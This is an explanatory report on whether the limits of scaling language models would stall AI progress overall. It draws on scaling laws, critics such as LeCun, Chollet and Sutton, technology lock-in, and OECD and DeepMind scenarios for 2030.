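# If Scaling Language Models Is a Dead End, Does AI Stall? What the History of Technology Supports

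## The argument and its terms

Most of the AI products that people used in 2026, such as chatbots and coding assistants, run on large language models, which are programs that learn how to continue a text from enormous quantities of text. For years developers improved these models mainly by making them bigger, or scaling them. Researchers disagree about whether that method is nearly exhausted, and this often leads to a second disagreement about whether AI as a whole would stop improving if it were. The two questions are easy to confuse because people use the same words for both. This report therefore uses "approach" for one family of methods for building AI, such as language models improved by scaling, and "the field" for AI as a whole, including all its approaches, inputs and researchers.

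### How a language model improves

A language model is a neural network, a set of simple computing units joined by connections. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of those connections, which researchers call the model's parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

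Reasoning training comes later and uses reinforcement learning, in which an automatic check rewards the model for working through a problem to a correct answer, for instance in mathematics or programming. The model learns to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. Those steps take computation each time somebody asks a question. Computation used to answer questions, rather than to train the model, is called inference compute. According to Bengio and colleagues, the gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from these later techniques, though larger pretraining runs have also continued to help.

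Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters. Investors found it attractive because its results were predictable.

### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each: a number for how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. As computation grew, the loss fell along a smooth curve, which in simplified notation is

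L = a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the measurements. Kaplan and colleagues put b at about 0.05 for computation spent in the best proportions. Ten times the computation then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A model with a loss of 3.00 would go to 2.67 with ten times the computation, to 2.38 with a hundred times and to 2.12 with a thousand times. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computation, as Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out, calling the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

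A power law of this kind means severely diminishing returns but no plateau. Each tenfold increase in computation takes ten times as much as the one before and removes the same 11% of the remaining error. Kaplan and colleagues found no bend at the top of their range, although they noted that the loss has to level off somewhere before zero. Later versions of the formula add a floor for that reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the loss as L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the error that no amount of scaling removes, partly because nobody can guess every next word. The steady percentage cut then applies only to the part above the floor, but the curve still never goes flat at any finite amount of computation. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, derives that the computation needed for a target loss grows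 without bound as the target nears the floor. On this picture, developers run out of money, chips or electricity before scaling stops reducing the loss.

The formula describes a pattern in past measurements, and Bengio and colleagues warn that it may break down at scales nobody has tried. It also concerns prediction error rather than abilities. A 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, stresses that users care about abilities, and that no known law governs which abilities appear at which size. GPT-3 and GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language models, each used about 70 times the computation of its predecessor, by Forethought's figures. With b at 0.05, that increase lowers the loss by only about 19%, yet people saw a clear leap in what the models could do. Conversely, OpenAI later discontinued GPT-4.5, even though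 Bengio and colleagues report that its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

### Curves over time and curves over effort

People who expect a plateau usually have another shape in mind, the S-curve: slow improvement, then fast, then slow again as performance approaches a ceiling. Its standard formula is

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

P(t) is performance at time t. K is the ceiling, the highest performance the approach can reach on the chosen measure, and r sets how steep the climb is. The inflection point, t0, is when performance reaches half of K and improvement begins to slow. If r is 1 per year, the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4 years. Long before t0, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Three years before the inflection point in this example, performance is at 4.7% of the ceiling, compared with 5.0% for a pure exponential.

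The words "on the chosen measure" matter because a test score cannot pass 100%. Scores on any test that models master will therefore level off, as at the top of an S-curve, whether or not the models keep improving at other things.

The choice of horizontal axis matters as much as the choice of vertical one. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a 2026 paper, fits this same S-curve to the "time horizon" of AI models. This measure, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task, based on how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The paper plots time horizon against each model's release date, whereas Richard Foster, the McKinsey consultant whose studies in the 1980s made the S-curve familiar to managers, plotted performance against effort. A scaling law also has effort on its horizontal axis, and its curve can look quite different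 when redrawn against time.

Forethought cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that training computation grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms divided the computation needed for a given result by about three each year. Together these are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in computation every year. With b at 0.05, the formula then gives a fall in loss of about 12% a year. Progress over time is steady despite dismal returns to effort, because effort grows exponentially. If developers stopped enlarging their training runs and found no better algorithms, progress over time would stop at once, even though the approach had come no nearer to a ceiling. A flat stretch on a chart of AI progress by date may therefore mean either that an approach has hit its limit or that developers have cut their budgets.

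### Three claims inside "dead end"

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has warned that the industry is heading toward a dead end (NYU, 2026), and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that several leading figures agree. The phrase "dead end" combines three claims that can be true or false independently.

One is that returns are falling, so each improvement takes more resources than the last. The scaling law implies this directly, and hardly anyone disputes it.

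Another is that the ceiling lies below the goal. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Narayanan and Kapoor's essay says is commonly defined as AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as any human. They see "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". This is a much stronger claim than falling returns and doesn't follow from it. If loss follows a power law, further gains take ever larger increases in scale, but loss can still reach any level above its floor. A low ceiling also doesn't require that returns have begun to fall, since an approach can be on the fastest part of its S-curve and still level off short of the goal.

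The last claim is that researchers must abandon the path. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) summarises similar advice, that human-like intelligence needs a new approach. But a language model that will never reach AGI may still be useful, or become a component of a system that does. Engineers also sometimes abandon a path that has no proven limit. In the 2000s, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount, chip makers stopped raising the clock speed of processors because further increases cost too much and benefited users little.

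Scaling language models is properly called a dead end only if its ceiling lies below the goal, so that developers could not reach the goal however much more effort they put in.

### From one approach to the whole field

With the terms fixed, the argument that AI will stall can be set out in steps.

1. Every technology has a limit, and improvement slows as the technology nears it.
2. The scaling of language models is a technology.
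3. The scaling of language models is near its limit.
4. Therefore language models will soon improve very little, however much developers spend on scaling them.
5. Recent progress in AI has come mostly from scaling language models.
6. Therefore AI will plateau.

Step 1 is safe enough. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves) annoying but grants that it is technically true. Step 3 is an empirical claim and far less secure, because an approach can have a limit without being near it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical about scaling, wrote in 2024 that it might have a couple of orders of magnitude left, or none. If step 3 is right, step 4 follows, but it concerns only one approach.

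Step 6 is a claim about the whole field, and no other step in the list establishes it. Even Step 5 describes only where past progress came from, not where future progress could come from. Alexander makes a similar objection in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He argues that even if sceptics are right that language models need a new paradigm, it doesn't follow that AGI is far off.

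A successor is a new approach that continues improvement after an older one nears its limit. The argument becomes valid if we add a premise that people who make it seldom state, either that no successor will arrive in time or that every successor has the same limit.

"In time" means early enough that the slowdown in language models never becomes a slowdown in AI. That is a demanding standard, because a new method still has to be developed after it is invented. Five years passed between the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and ChatGPT. Alexander attributes most of that delay to the work of scaling up, which developers have now done. The premise about successors appears openly in one place, the scenarios for 2030 that the OECD prepared for the report by Bengio and colleagues. In the scenario where progress stalls, existing approaches hit fundamental limits, and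 the OECD lists a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs as one possible cause.

In the shared-limit version, AI stalls because a successor needs the same inputs as language models. If language models stall because chips, electricity or investors' patience run out, a successor that needs just as much of them will stall too. The case is weaker if they stall because text runs out. Bengio and colleagues put the stock of high-quality text on the public internet at roughly 10 trillion tokens and say that training sets already approach it. But a successor might learn from video or need much less data. Forethought observes that people reach general intelligence without reading an entire internet.

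Applying step 1 directly to AI would avoid the extra premise, but it would show only that AI, as a technology, has some limit. How high that limit is and when AI will reach it would remain unknown, and the argument would no longer depend on the state of language models.

The argument also depends on where one approach ends and the next begins. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* hypothesizes that the abilities of base models, the product of pretraining, levelled off, while reasoning training kept the total growing for a period. If that is what happened, people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about step 3. Someone who counts reasoning training as a new approach will say that scaling stalled and a successor arrived in time, while someone who counts it as more scaling of language models will say that the approach never stalled.

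The opposite mistake is to assume that the field will find a successor now because it always has before. Alexander comes close to it when he predicts that, if scaling hits a wall, laboratories will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, after which scaling will continue "from wherever it left off". He has other reasons for optimism, but the track record alone can't support the prediction, because any field that is still advancing has, by definition, replaced every approach that ran out so far. Alexander's own example of airspeed shows how such a run can end. The airspeed record climbed to about 3,500 km/h through three or four generations of engine, each taking over when the last reached its limit. At every handover, an observer could have said that engineers always find a successor, but then nobody had the economic or regulatory will to build the next engine, and the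 record still stands.

That inference also assumes too much about timing when it says "now." Alexander's list of landmarks leading to language models dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, to 1967 and the next entry, modern deep learning, to 2010. The list is short and skips a lot of useful work in between. Even so, someone in 1967 who expected the next landmark soon would have been right that a successor would come, but decades too early.

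Three views of what happens next fill this gap differently. The first is that scaling language models is exhausted, or soon will be, and another approach will take over and carry AI further. The second is that the whole field will slow because its obstacles, such as scarce inputs and ideas that grow harder to find, will also hold back any successor. The third is that progress continues after individual methods reach their limits, so the field's overall trend is a better guide to its future than the limits of the leading approach.

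## The view that scaling is exhausted but AI is not

Researchers who call language models a dead end often expect a great deal from AI. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), Yann LeCun says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. He disputes that scaling language models is the way to get there, as do four other prominent critics: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI; Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning; François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of AI tests; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades. The five disagree about what is wrong with language models, and even more about what should replace them.

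### Predicting words and predicting the world

LeCun's objection starts with the training task, which is to predict the next word. This works because the number of possible words is limited, so a model can give each one a probability. A model can't do the same for video because there are too many possible frames. Even a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256^30,000 forms, a number with more than 72,000 digits. Most of the detail in a video is also unpredictable, and LeCun thinks a system learns little from trying to predict it.

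His replacement is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has two parts that train together: an encoder E, which turns an observation into a compact description, and a predictor P, which works only with those descriptions. In simplified notation, training reduces

error = ‖P(E(x_t), a_t) − E(x_(t+1))‖²

where x_t is the observation at time t and a_t is an action. Because the system never has to reproduce pixels, the encoder can discard whatever nobody could predict. There is an obvious way for this to go wrong. If the encoder gives every observation the same description, the error is zero and the system has learned nothing. LeCun names this "collapse" as the main difficulty.

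A world model is a system that predicts the results of actions. It can plan by imagining different sequences of actions and choosing the one whose predicted result comes closest to the goal. According to LeCun, a pure language model does not search this way, so developers must train it for each kind of situation, and there will always be questions they haven't trained it to answer.

There are modest early results. TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot-control data. In controlled laboratories, it completed 65% to 80% of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. H-JEPA, a newer design from October 2026, stacks several such models. The upper ones predict further ahead and pass sub-goals to the lower ones.

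World models have limits of their own. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a November 2026 preprint by Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku, in which an unknown current pushes a boat off course. The researchers prove that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't determine where the boat would have gone on another heading in the same current, however much data or capacity the model has. Their remedy combines the observed outcome with the model's predictions for other actions. In four physics simulators, it raised R², the share of variation in the outcomes that the predictions account for, from 38–46% to 86–96% without retraining. The remedy works only under certain physical and mathematical conditions, but it is a new idea that partly overcame a limit scaling could not remove.

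LeCun also makes a weaker argument based on quantities of data. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports his estimate that a typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person roughly 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day. He says a four-year-old has taken in even more raw data through sight and touch. But LeCun himself says most raw sensory detail is useless for prediction, so the amount of raw data is a poor measure of how much there was to learn.

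LeCun does not expect quick success. In his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports that he said in September that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge, but not in the next three years. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects the first public release from his startup, AMI Labs, around May 2028, and gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

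### Learning, novelty and reliability

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that today's models generalise far worse than people do. He grants that more data, parameters and computation will still bring progress, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了?* (2026), but doubts that they can repeat the leaps of the past decade. He described the new period as an age of research "again, just with big computers", a remark Transformer also quotes. He told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a human was five to 20 years away.

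Sutskever has not disclosed what he would put in place of today's models. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had no product and had given no public demonstration when Nvidia invested in July 2026. Sutskever said only that he had research that deserved scaling, and the deal should multiply SSI's training capacity by ten. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported expectations of a first release. If its headline is right that SSI is building a language model, Sutskever's replacement for today's models may be a language model that learns differently.

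Sutton wants a more thorough break. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say and never discover what happens when they act. In his view, they have no goal in the world, so no outcome can show that they were wrong, and they stop learning once training ends. He proposes agents that learn continually from their own experience, by trial and error. Supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods backed by computation beat methods built on human knowledge. But Sutton considers a model trained on human writing to be built on human knowledge. For years he has put the odds of human-level AI by 2040 at about even.

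Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argues that a language model stores and recombines an enormous number of patterns, and that it performs poorly on tasks unlike anything in its training. His remedy is program synthesis, in which a system writes a small program to solve each new problem. A neural network guides the search so that the system doesn't have to try every possible program. He founded a company, Ndea, to build such a system. In 2025 he estimated that AGI was about five years away, down from his earlier estimate of ten.

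In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argues that each generation of models has kept the same faults: hallucinations, unreliability and occasional absurd reasoning. His main example is xAI's Grok 3, which used 15 times the computation of Grok 2 but still described an earthquake in Montana that never happened and could not label the parts of a bicycle. He expected reasoning models to help mostly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data. Marcus has long favoured neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with software that manipulates explicit symbols by exact rules. In the article he gives no date for a replacement, but he considers AGI increasingly unlikely in the near term and calls for "genuinely new ideas".

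### How far these objections reach

Most of these defects are specific to language models, and whatever follows may not share them. A world model doesn't predict words, and Sutton's agent doesn't imitate people. A program that Chollet's system writes for a new puzzle needn't resemble anything it has stored. If the critics are right, developers have chosen the wrong method, and progress could be rapid once they choose a better one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar argument against an earlier approach to AI.

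Sutskever's objection applies more broadly than the others. Transformer illustrates slow learning by comparing a writer who qualified for a driving licence after 50 supervised hours with Waymo's driving software, which has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. Waymo's software isn't a language model, so inefficient learning seems to be a fault of current neural networks in general, and a successor built from neural networks, such as JEPA, could have the same fault.

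The critics also agree with each other less than they seem to. When Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, LeCun publicly ridiculed him. LeCun still builds neural networks, while Marcus favors explicit symbols, which are close to the hand-built knowledge that Sutton's essay warns against. The field can continue if just one of the proposed replacements works, but the fact that five people reject scaling for different reasons is weak evidence for any particular replacement. Several of these critics have also raised money on the premise that the leading laboratories are stuck. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and notes that language models may reach AGI before any alternative is ready.

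### How a dominant approach can delay its successor

One of the critics' arguments applies to AI as a whole, not only to language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Chollet's June 2024 remark to Patel that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. Chollet's reasons were that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research and that language models had drawn attention and money away from everything else. LeCun makes a similar complaint. Alliancy reports him as saying that the big companies are all pursuing the same dominant approach and that none can leave it without risking falling behind. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) explains that he left Meta after the company turned its effort to catching up on language models.

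In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Users choose in turn between technologies A and B, both of which become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose A gives its next user a benefit of 10 + 0.1n and B gives 4 + 0.3n, where n is the number of people who have already chosen that technology. The first user compares 10 with 4 and takes A. This raises A's benefit and leaves B's at 4, so every later user takes A too. Yet B would match A if each had 30 users, and if each had 100, B would give 34 and A would give 20. In Arthur's fuller model, users have different tastes and arrive in random order. Chance can then give one technology such a large lead that even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it.

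In this example, A would keep winning even if it stopped improving, because 10 is still more than 4. An exhausted approach can therefore hold its position for a long time. A sponsor who pays for B's first 30 adoptions at a loss would break the lock-in, but Arthur's basic model has no sponsors.

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) applies a related idea to computing. A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks struggled for decades, then succeeded when graphics chips built for video games proved good at the arithmetic they need. Companies now design chips around neural networks, which makes it harder to fairly test ideas that need a different kind of computation. This may hold back program search and symbolic reasoning. It probably affects JEPA much less, since JEPA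 also uses neural networks, and SSI has used Google's chips and will now use Nvidia's.

AI also has many funders. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that raised a combined $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. LeCun's startup raised more than $1 billion, and SSI has reportedly raised $8 billion. Not all of this money goes to alternatives (Thinking Machines Lab, one of the 29, sells a platform for customising existing kinds of model), and it is small beside the hundreds of billions that LeCun says investors have put into language models. But the boom that drew researchers to language models is also funding some of them to work on alternatives. It is hard to imagine that investors would have given such sums to laboratories without products before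 ChatGPT.

The complaint about secrecy is better supported. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) suggests that the boom may slow breakthroughs compared with the previous decade, when companies gave leading academics immense resources and let them publish immediately. New laboratories don't necessarily fix this. Only slightly more than half of the 29 had published any code, and SSI has shown its research to almost nobody.

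Nobody can check the figure of five to ten years, because it compares the present with a history without ChatGPT. Chollet halved his estimate of the time to AGI within about a year of giving it. His revision doesn't refute the setback, but it suggests that the boom produced something he had not expected, even if it also crowded out other work.

### The record on Chollet's tests

Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests to measure the ability he thought language models lacked. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People usually manage this from two or three examples. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

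Language models have improved quickly on these tests. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. On ARC-AGI-3, it rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the September score on the standard harness, the common software the foundation uses to connect different models to the games.

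The critics had already argued that gains of this kind do not come from scaling in the old sense. In a June 2025 talk, Chollet said that developers had enlarged base models about 50,000-fold while scores on the first ARC test rose only from zero to around 10%. Scores jumped when models began to adapt to each problem as they worked on it. LeCun likewise says that systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". Marcus argued in July 2025 that models that write and run code are neurosymbolic hybrids, and that they vindicate him.

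This answer has some merit, but the evidence makes it difficult for critics to defend both the claim that scaling is a dead end and the claim that it will lead to a decade of lost progress. If these systems are a new approach, they came from the same laboratories that were supposedly too committed to the old one to look for a successor, and they came during the boom. That counts against the crowding-out argument. If they are still the old approach, then that approach has mastered one test designed to expose its limits and more than half of the next.

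Chollet has another reply, which the scores do not refute. He has said since 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, a score of 92.5% on one test is a reason to write a harder one. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that he could still devise such tasks, though six months later much of the gap between people and AI on that test had closed.

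This evidence counts least against LeCun's view, because coloured grids and small games on a screen have none of the noise and irrelevant detail that he says word-like prediction cannot handle. On 16 September 2026, less than two weeks after the 62.7% result, he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

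## The view that the whole field will slow

LeCun, Sutton and the other critics think AI will keep advancing once researchers adopt a better approach. But someone could agree with them about language models and still expect AI as a whole to slow down. A better approach may need money, chips, electricity and data that have run short, and nobody can say when it will arrive. An industry that has put most of its effort into one approach may also have few others ready. Any of these would be a reason to doubt that a successor to language models will arrive in time to prevent a slowdown.

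### The same money, chips and electricity

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that more computation, more data and larger models produced 60% to 95% of the improvement in next-word prediction between 2012 and 2023, and that better algorithms produced the rest. The computation used in a training run grows fourfold each year, but a dollar buys only about 30% more computation each year. The cost of training a frontier model therefore rose about 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a current run costs about $500 million. At the same rate of growth, a run four years later would cost about $31 billion ($500 million × 2.8^4).

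Hobbs and colleagues expect electricity to be the first physical input to run short, around 2030. The largest training run that year might draw 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all the data centres in the United States today. Bengio and colleagues think power and chips will probably be sufficient until 2030 if investment continues, but they are much less sure that it will. If AI products don't earn enough, companies may cut their spending sharply, and training computation would then grow much more slowly.

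A world model trained on video runs on the same kinds of chips and electricity as a language model, and the search for a successor may need them too. Hobbs and colleagues cite one analysis in which the most important recent algorithms gave little or no benefit in small models and large benefits in big ones. A laboratory short of chips could therefore test the right idea on a small model and see little benefit. But they also cite another analysis, which found that limits on computation were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

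The physical part of this argument doesn't depend on language models reaching a limit, because a power shortage would slow developers even if scaling still worked. If scaling stopped working, many chips would become available for other uses. The financial part depends more on whether language models reach a limit. Investors who lose money on stalled models may refuse to fund a replacement, although they could also lose money while models keep improving, if customers don't value the improvements.

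### Waiting for a breakthrough

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level. It distinguishes extensions of today's methods from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture, and describes paradigm shifts and their effects as nearly impossible to predict.

Unpredictable doesn't mean late, however. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random, on average once every τ years. The chance that none arrives in the next T years is

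P(none) = e^(−T/τ)

Hobbs and colleagues give the transformer and reasoning models as examples of transformative innovations. The transformer appeared in 2017 and OpenAI's first reasoning models seven years later, in 2024. The chance of four years without another breakthrough is about 56% if τ is 7 years and about 26% if τ is 3 years. Two events are too few to tell which value is closer, and the rate may change anyway. Genewein and colleagues suggest that laboratories might look harder for new paradigms if scaling hit a ceiling.

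Small improvements also matter. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the transformer accounted for more than 10% of the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but most of the gain came from other innovations, many of them minor. Such improvements could continue for years without a breakthrough, though they might also become harder to find.

The dominance of language models makes the wait for the next approach riskier if that approach has to be very different. Genewein and colleagues describe a very large community working on extensions such as better memory and continual learning. If one of those extensions is enough, the focus on language models helps, because the people developing it already have access to the biggest models. But AI may need something like Chollet's program search, which far fewer people are working on. Hobbs and colleagues note that the concentration of money,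 computing power and talent in a few companies could speed progress or slow it, but they don't say which effect is stronger.

The uncertainty about breakthroughs and the shortage of alternatives matter only if language models reach a limit. As long as scaling works, AI can keep improving without a successor to them.

### Four scenarios for 2030

Hobbs and colleagues turned these uncertainties into four scenarios. They reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine experts, extrapolated trends and used foresight methods such as horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios. Bengio and colleagues condensed them for their own report.

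In the "progress stalls" scenario, existing methods hit fundamental limits soon after 2025. Larger models and more reasoning training might stop producing new abilities, or developers might run out of computation, data or investment. In "progress slows", deep learning matures and researchers have already made the easiest discoveries. Scaling still helps, but less than developers hoped, so investors become less willing to fund more of it. Bottlenecks in energy, data and infrastructure slow progress further. The historical comparisons are the speed of passenger aircraft for the stall and the discovery of antibiotics for the slowdown. Recent trends persist in "progress continues", while in "progress accelerates" AI systems increasingly help to develop better ones.

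In the original version of the stall, existing methods reach their limits and no innovation comparable to the transformer appears, and both conditions matter. The condensed version makes the lack of a breakthrough just one possible cause, so it is easier to miss that reaching those limits would not be enough by itself. Hobbs and colleagues also allow for stalls with nontechnical causes, such as governments restricting AI or investors abandoning it.

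The scenarios extrapolate METR's time horizon for software tasks, starting at about 137 minutes with a doubling time of seven months.

| Scenario | Assumption | Software tasks completed half the time by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | The horizon doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | The horizon doubles every seven months | 24 days |
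| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

These are 24-hour days, so "2 days" means 48 hours of human work, more than a normal working week. In the slowing scenario, if the first doubling takes seven months, the next three take 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months. The total time for n doublings is 7(1.3^n − 1)/0.3 months. Eight doublings would take about 14 years, compared with less than five at the original rate. The horizon would still keep growing, and it has a ceiling only in the stall scenario.

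The percentages are illustrative, and Hobbs and colleagues decline to give any scenario a probability. The experts they interviewed described performance in 2030 that matched "slows" or "continues", but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, including, for some, a stall.

Their evidence stopped in October 2025, and AI soon passed parts of the stall scenario. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least four times the stall scenario's figure for 2030. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the estimate can't show whether any model has reached the 48 hours in the "progress slows" scenario.

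The stall scenario also describes systems that can do "some university level mathematics". By late 2026, Genewein and colleagues could cite an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that software can check. Even if some of the unchecked results turn out to be wrong, this work is closer to the researcher-level reasoning expected in the slowing scenario. They also mention the use of AI to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. That resembles the month-long software projects in the "progress continues" scenario, but one success is little evidence of how often AI can complete such projects. A translation can also be tested against a working original.

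Other parts of the stall scenario remain plausible. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning as an open problem and say that models struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments. AI could also stall later, at a higher level of capability. Hobbs and colleagues themselves suggest that progress might stay rapid until 2027 and then plateau.

### Who predicts a slowdown

Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who wrote *The Scaling Paradox*, predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with perhaps a little in 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). His main reason is that reasoning training began with a small share of the available computation, so developers could expand it much faster than their total budgets. In February 2026 he thought it could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then roughly tenfold again, after which it could grow only as fast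 as the whole budget. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same slowdown, with growth falling from about tenfold a year to fourfold, perhaps as early as 2026. Genewein and colleagues report that the training stages after pretraining have since begun to match and overtake pretraining in computation used, which suggests that much of Ord's first tenfold increase has already happened.

Ord expected time horizons to keep rising, so the longer ones in 2026 don't refute his forecast. He expected the rise partly because developers were spending more on inference, and METR's measure takes little account of cost. He also argued that reasoning training mainly improves abilities that developers can reward automatically, so test scores now exaggerate progress elsewhere. These points are reasonable, but they make his forecast harder to check. A fair test would have to account for the cost of each result and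 include tasks that aren't scored automatically.

His forecast follows directly from language-model scaling running out in pretraining, reasoning training and inference. It applies to the whole field only if nothing replaces these kinds of scaling, and he doesn't claim to know that nothing will. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he wrote that scaling might become about half as important as before, but that new ideas could revive it or give developers something else to scale.

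Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument is mainly about the danger of extending a trend line, though they are often grouped with people who expect AI to stall. Progress can stop abruptly, as it did with processor clock speeds, without any sign of it in the earlier trend. They thought customers already had more capability than they could afford to use, which was pushing developers toward smaller models.

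They made a similar argument about data. More is always available, but each new source costs more and may contain less usable data than it seems to. YouTube held about 150 billion minutes of video, yet they estimated that its usable speech would amount to far less text than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. They also suspected that language models mostly learn tasks represented in their training data. If so, more data eventually stops helping because it contains no new tasks. Like Marcus, they expected AI-generated training data to help mainly in exceptional areas such as programming. The gains from reasoning training have so far matched that expectation.

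Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about language models and don't extend it to the whole field. They describe AI's history as a ladder with an unknown number of steps left, and say researchers have always been terrible at predicting how far the current step will take them and when the next will come. That is also a reason to be cautious about forecasting a long wait for the next step. Their advice against extrapolation holds even if scaling has years left, but it gives no reason to expect the field to slow at any particular time.

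### Obstacles that would outlast language models

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles that might slow AI progress, suggest ways around each, and leave open whether a slowdown will happen. They discuss progress from AGI to superintelligence, but most of the obstacles could also appear earlier.

| Obstacle | Does it depend on a limit to language models? | Would it hold back a successor? |
|---|---|---|
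| Suitable training data runs short | Yes | Only if it needs similar data |
| Money, chips or natural resources run short | No | Yes, if it costs as much |
| Large pretrained neural networks cannot reach AGI | Yes | Yes, if it is another such network |
| Research gets harder | No | Yes, unless AI does enough of the research |
| AI cannot form concepts beyond human ones | Yes | Less, if it learns from raw observation |
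| Evaluation cannot keep up | No | Yes |
| Society deliberately slows AI | No | Yes |

The difficulty with new concepts is the closest to LeCun's and Sutton's complaints. Genewein and colleagues call it the "abstraction barrier". They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, and doubt that it could reason its way to general relativity without ideas such as universal gravitation. A system that learned directly from the physical world might escape this limit, but it would have to wait for real experiments, and faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions. A successor to language models could therefore overcome their weakness and still improve more slowly than they did.

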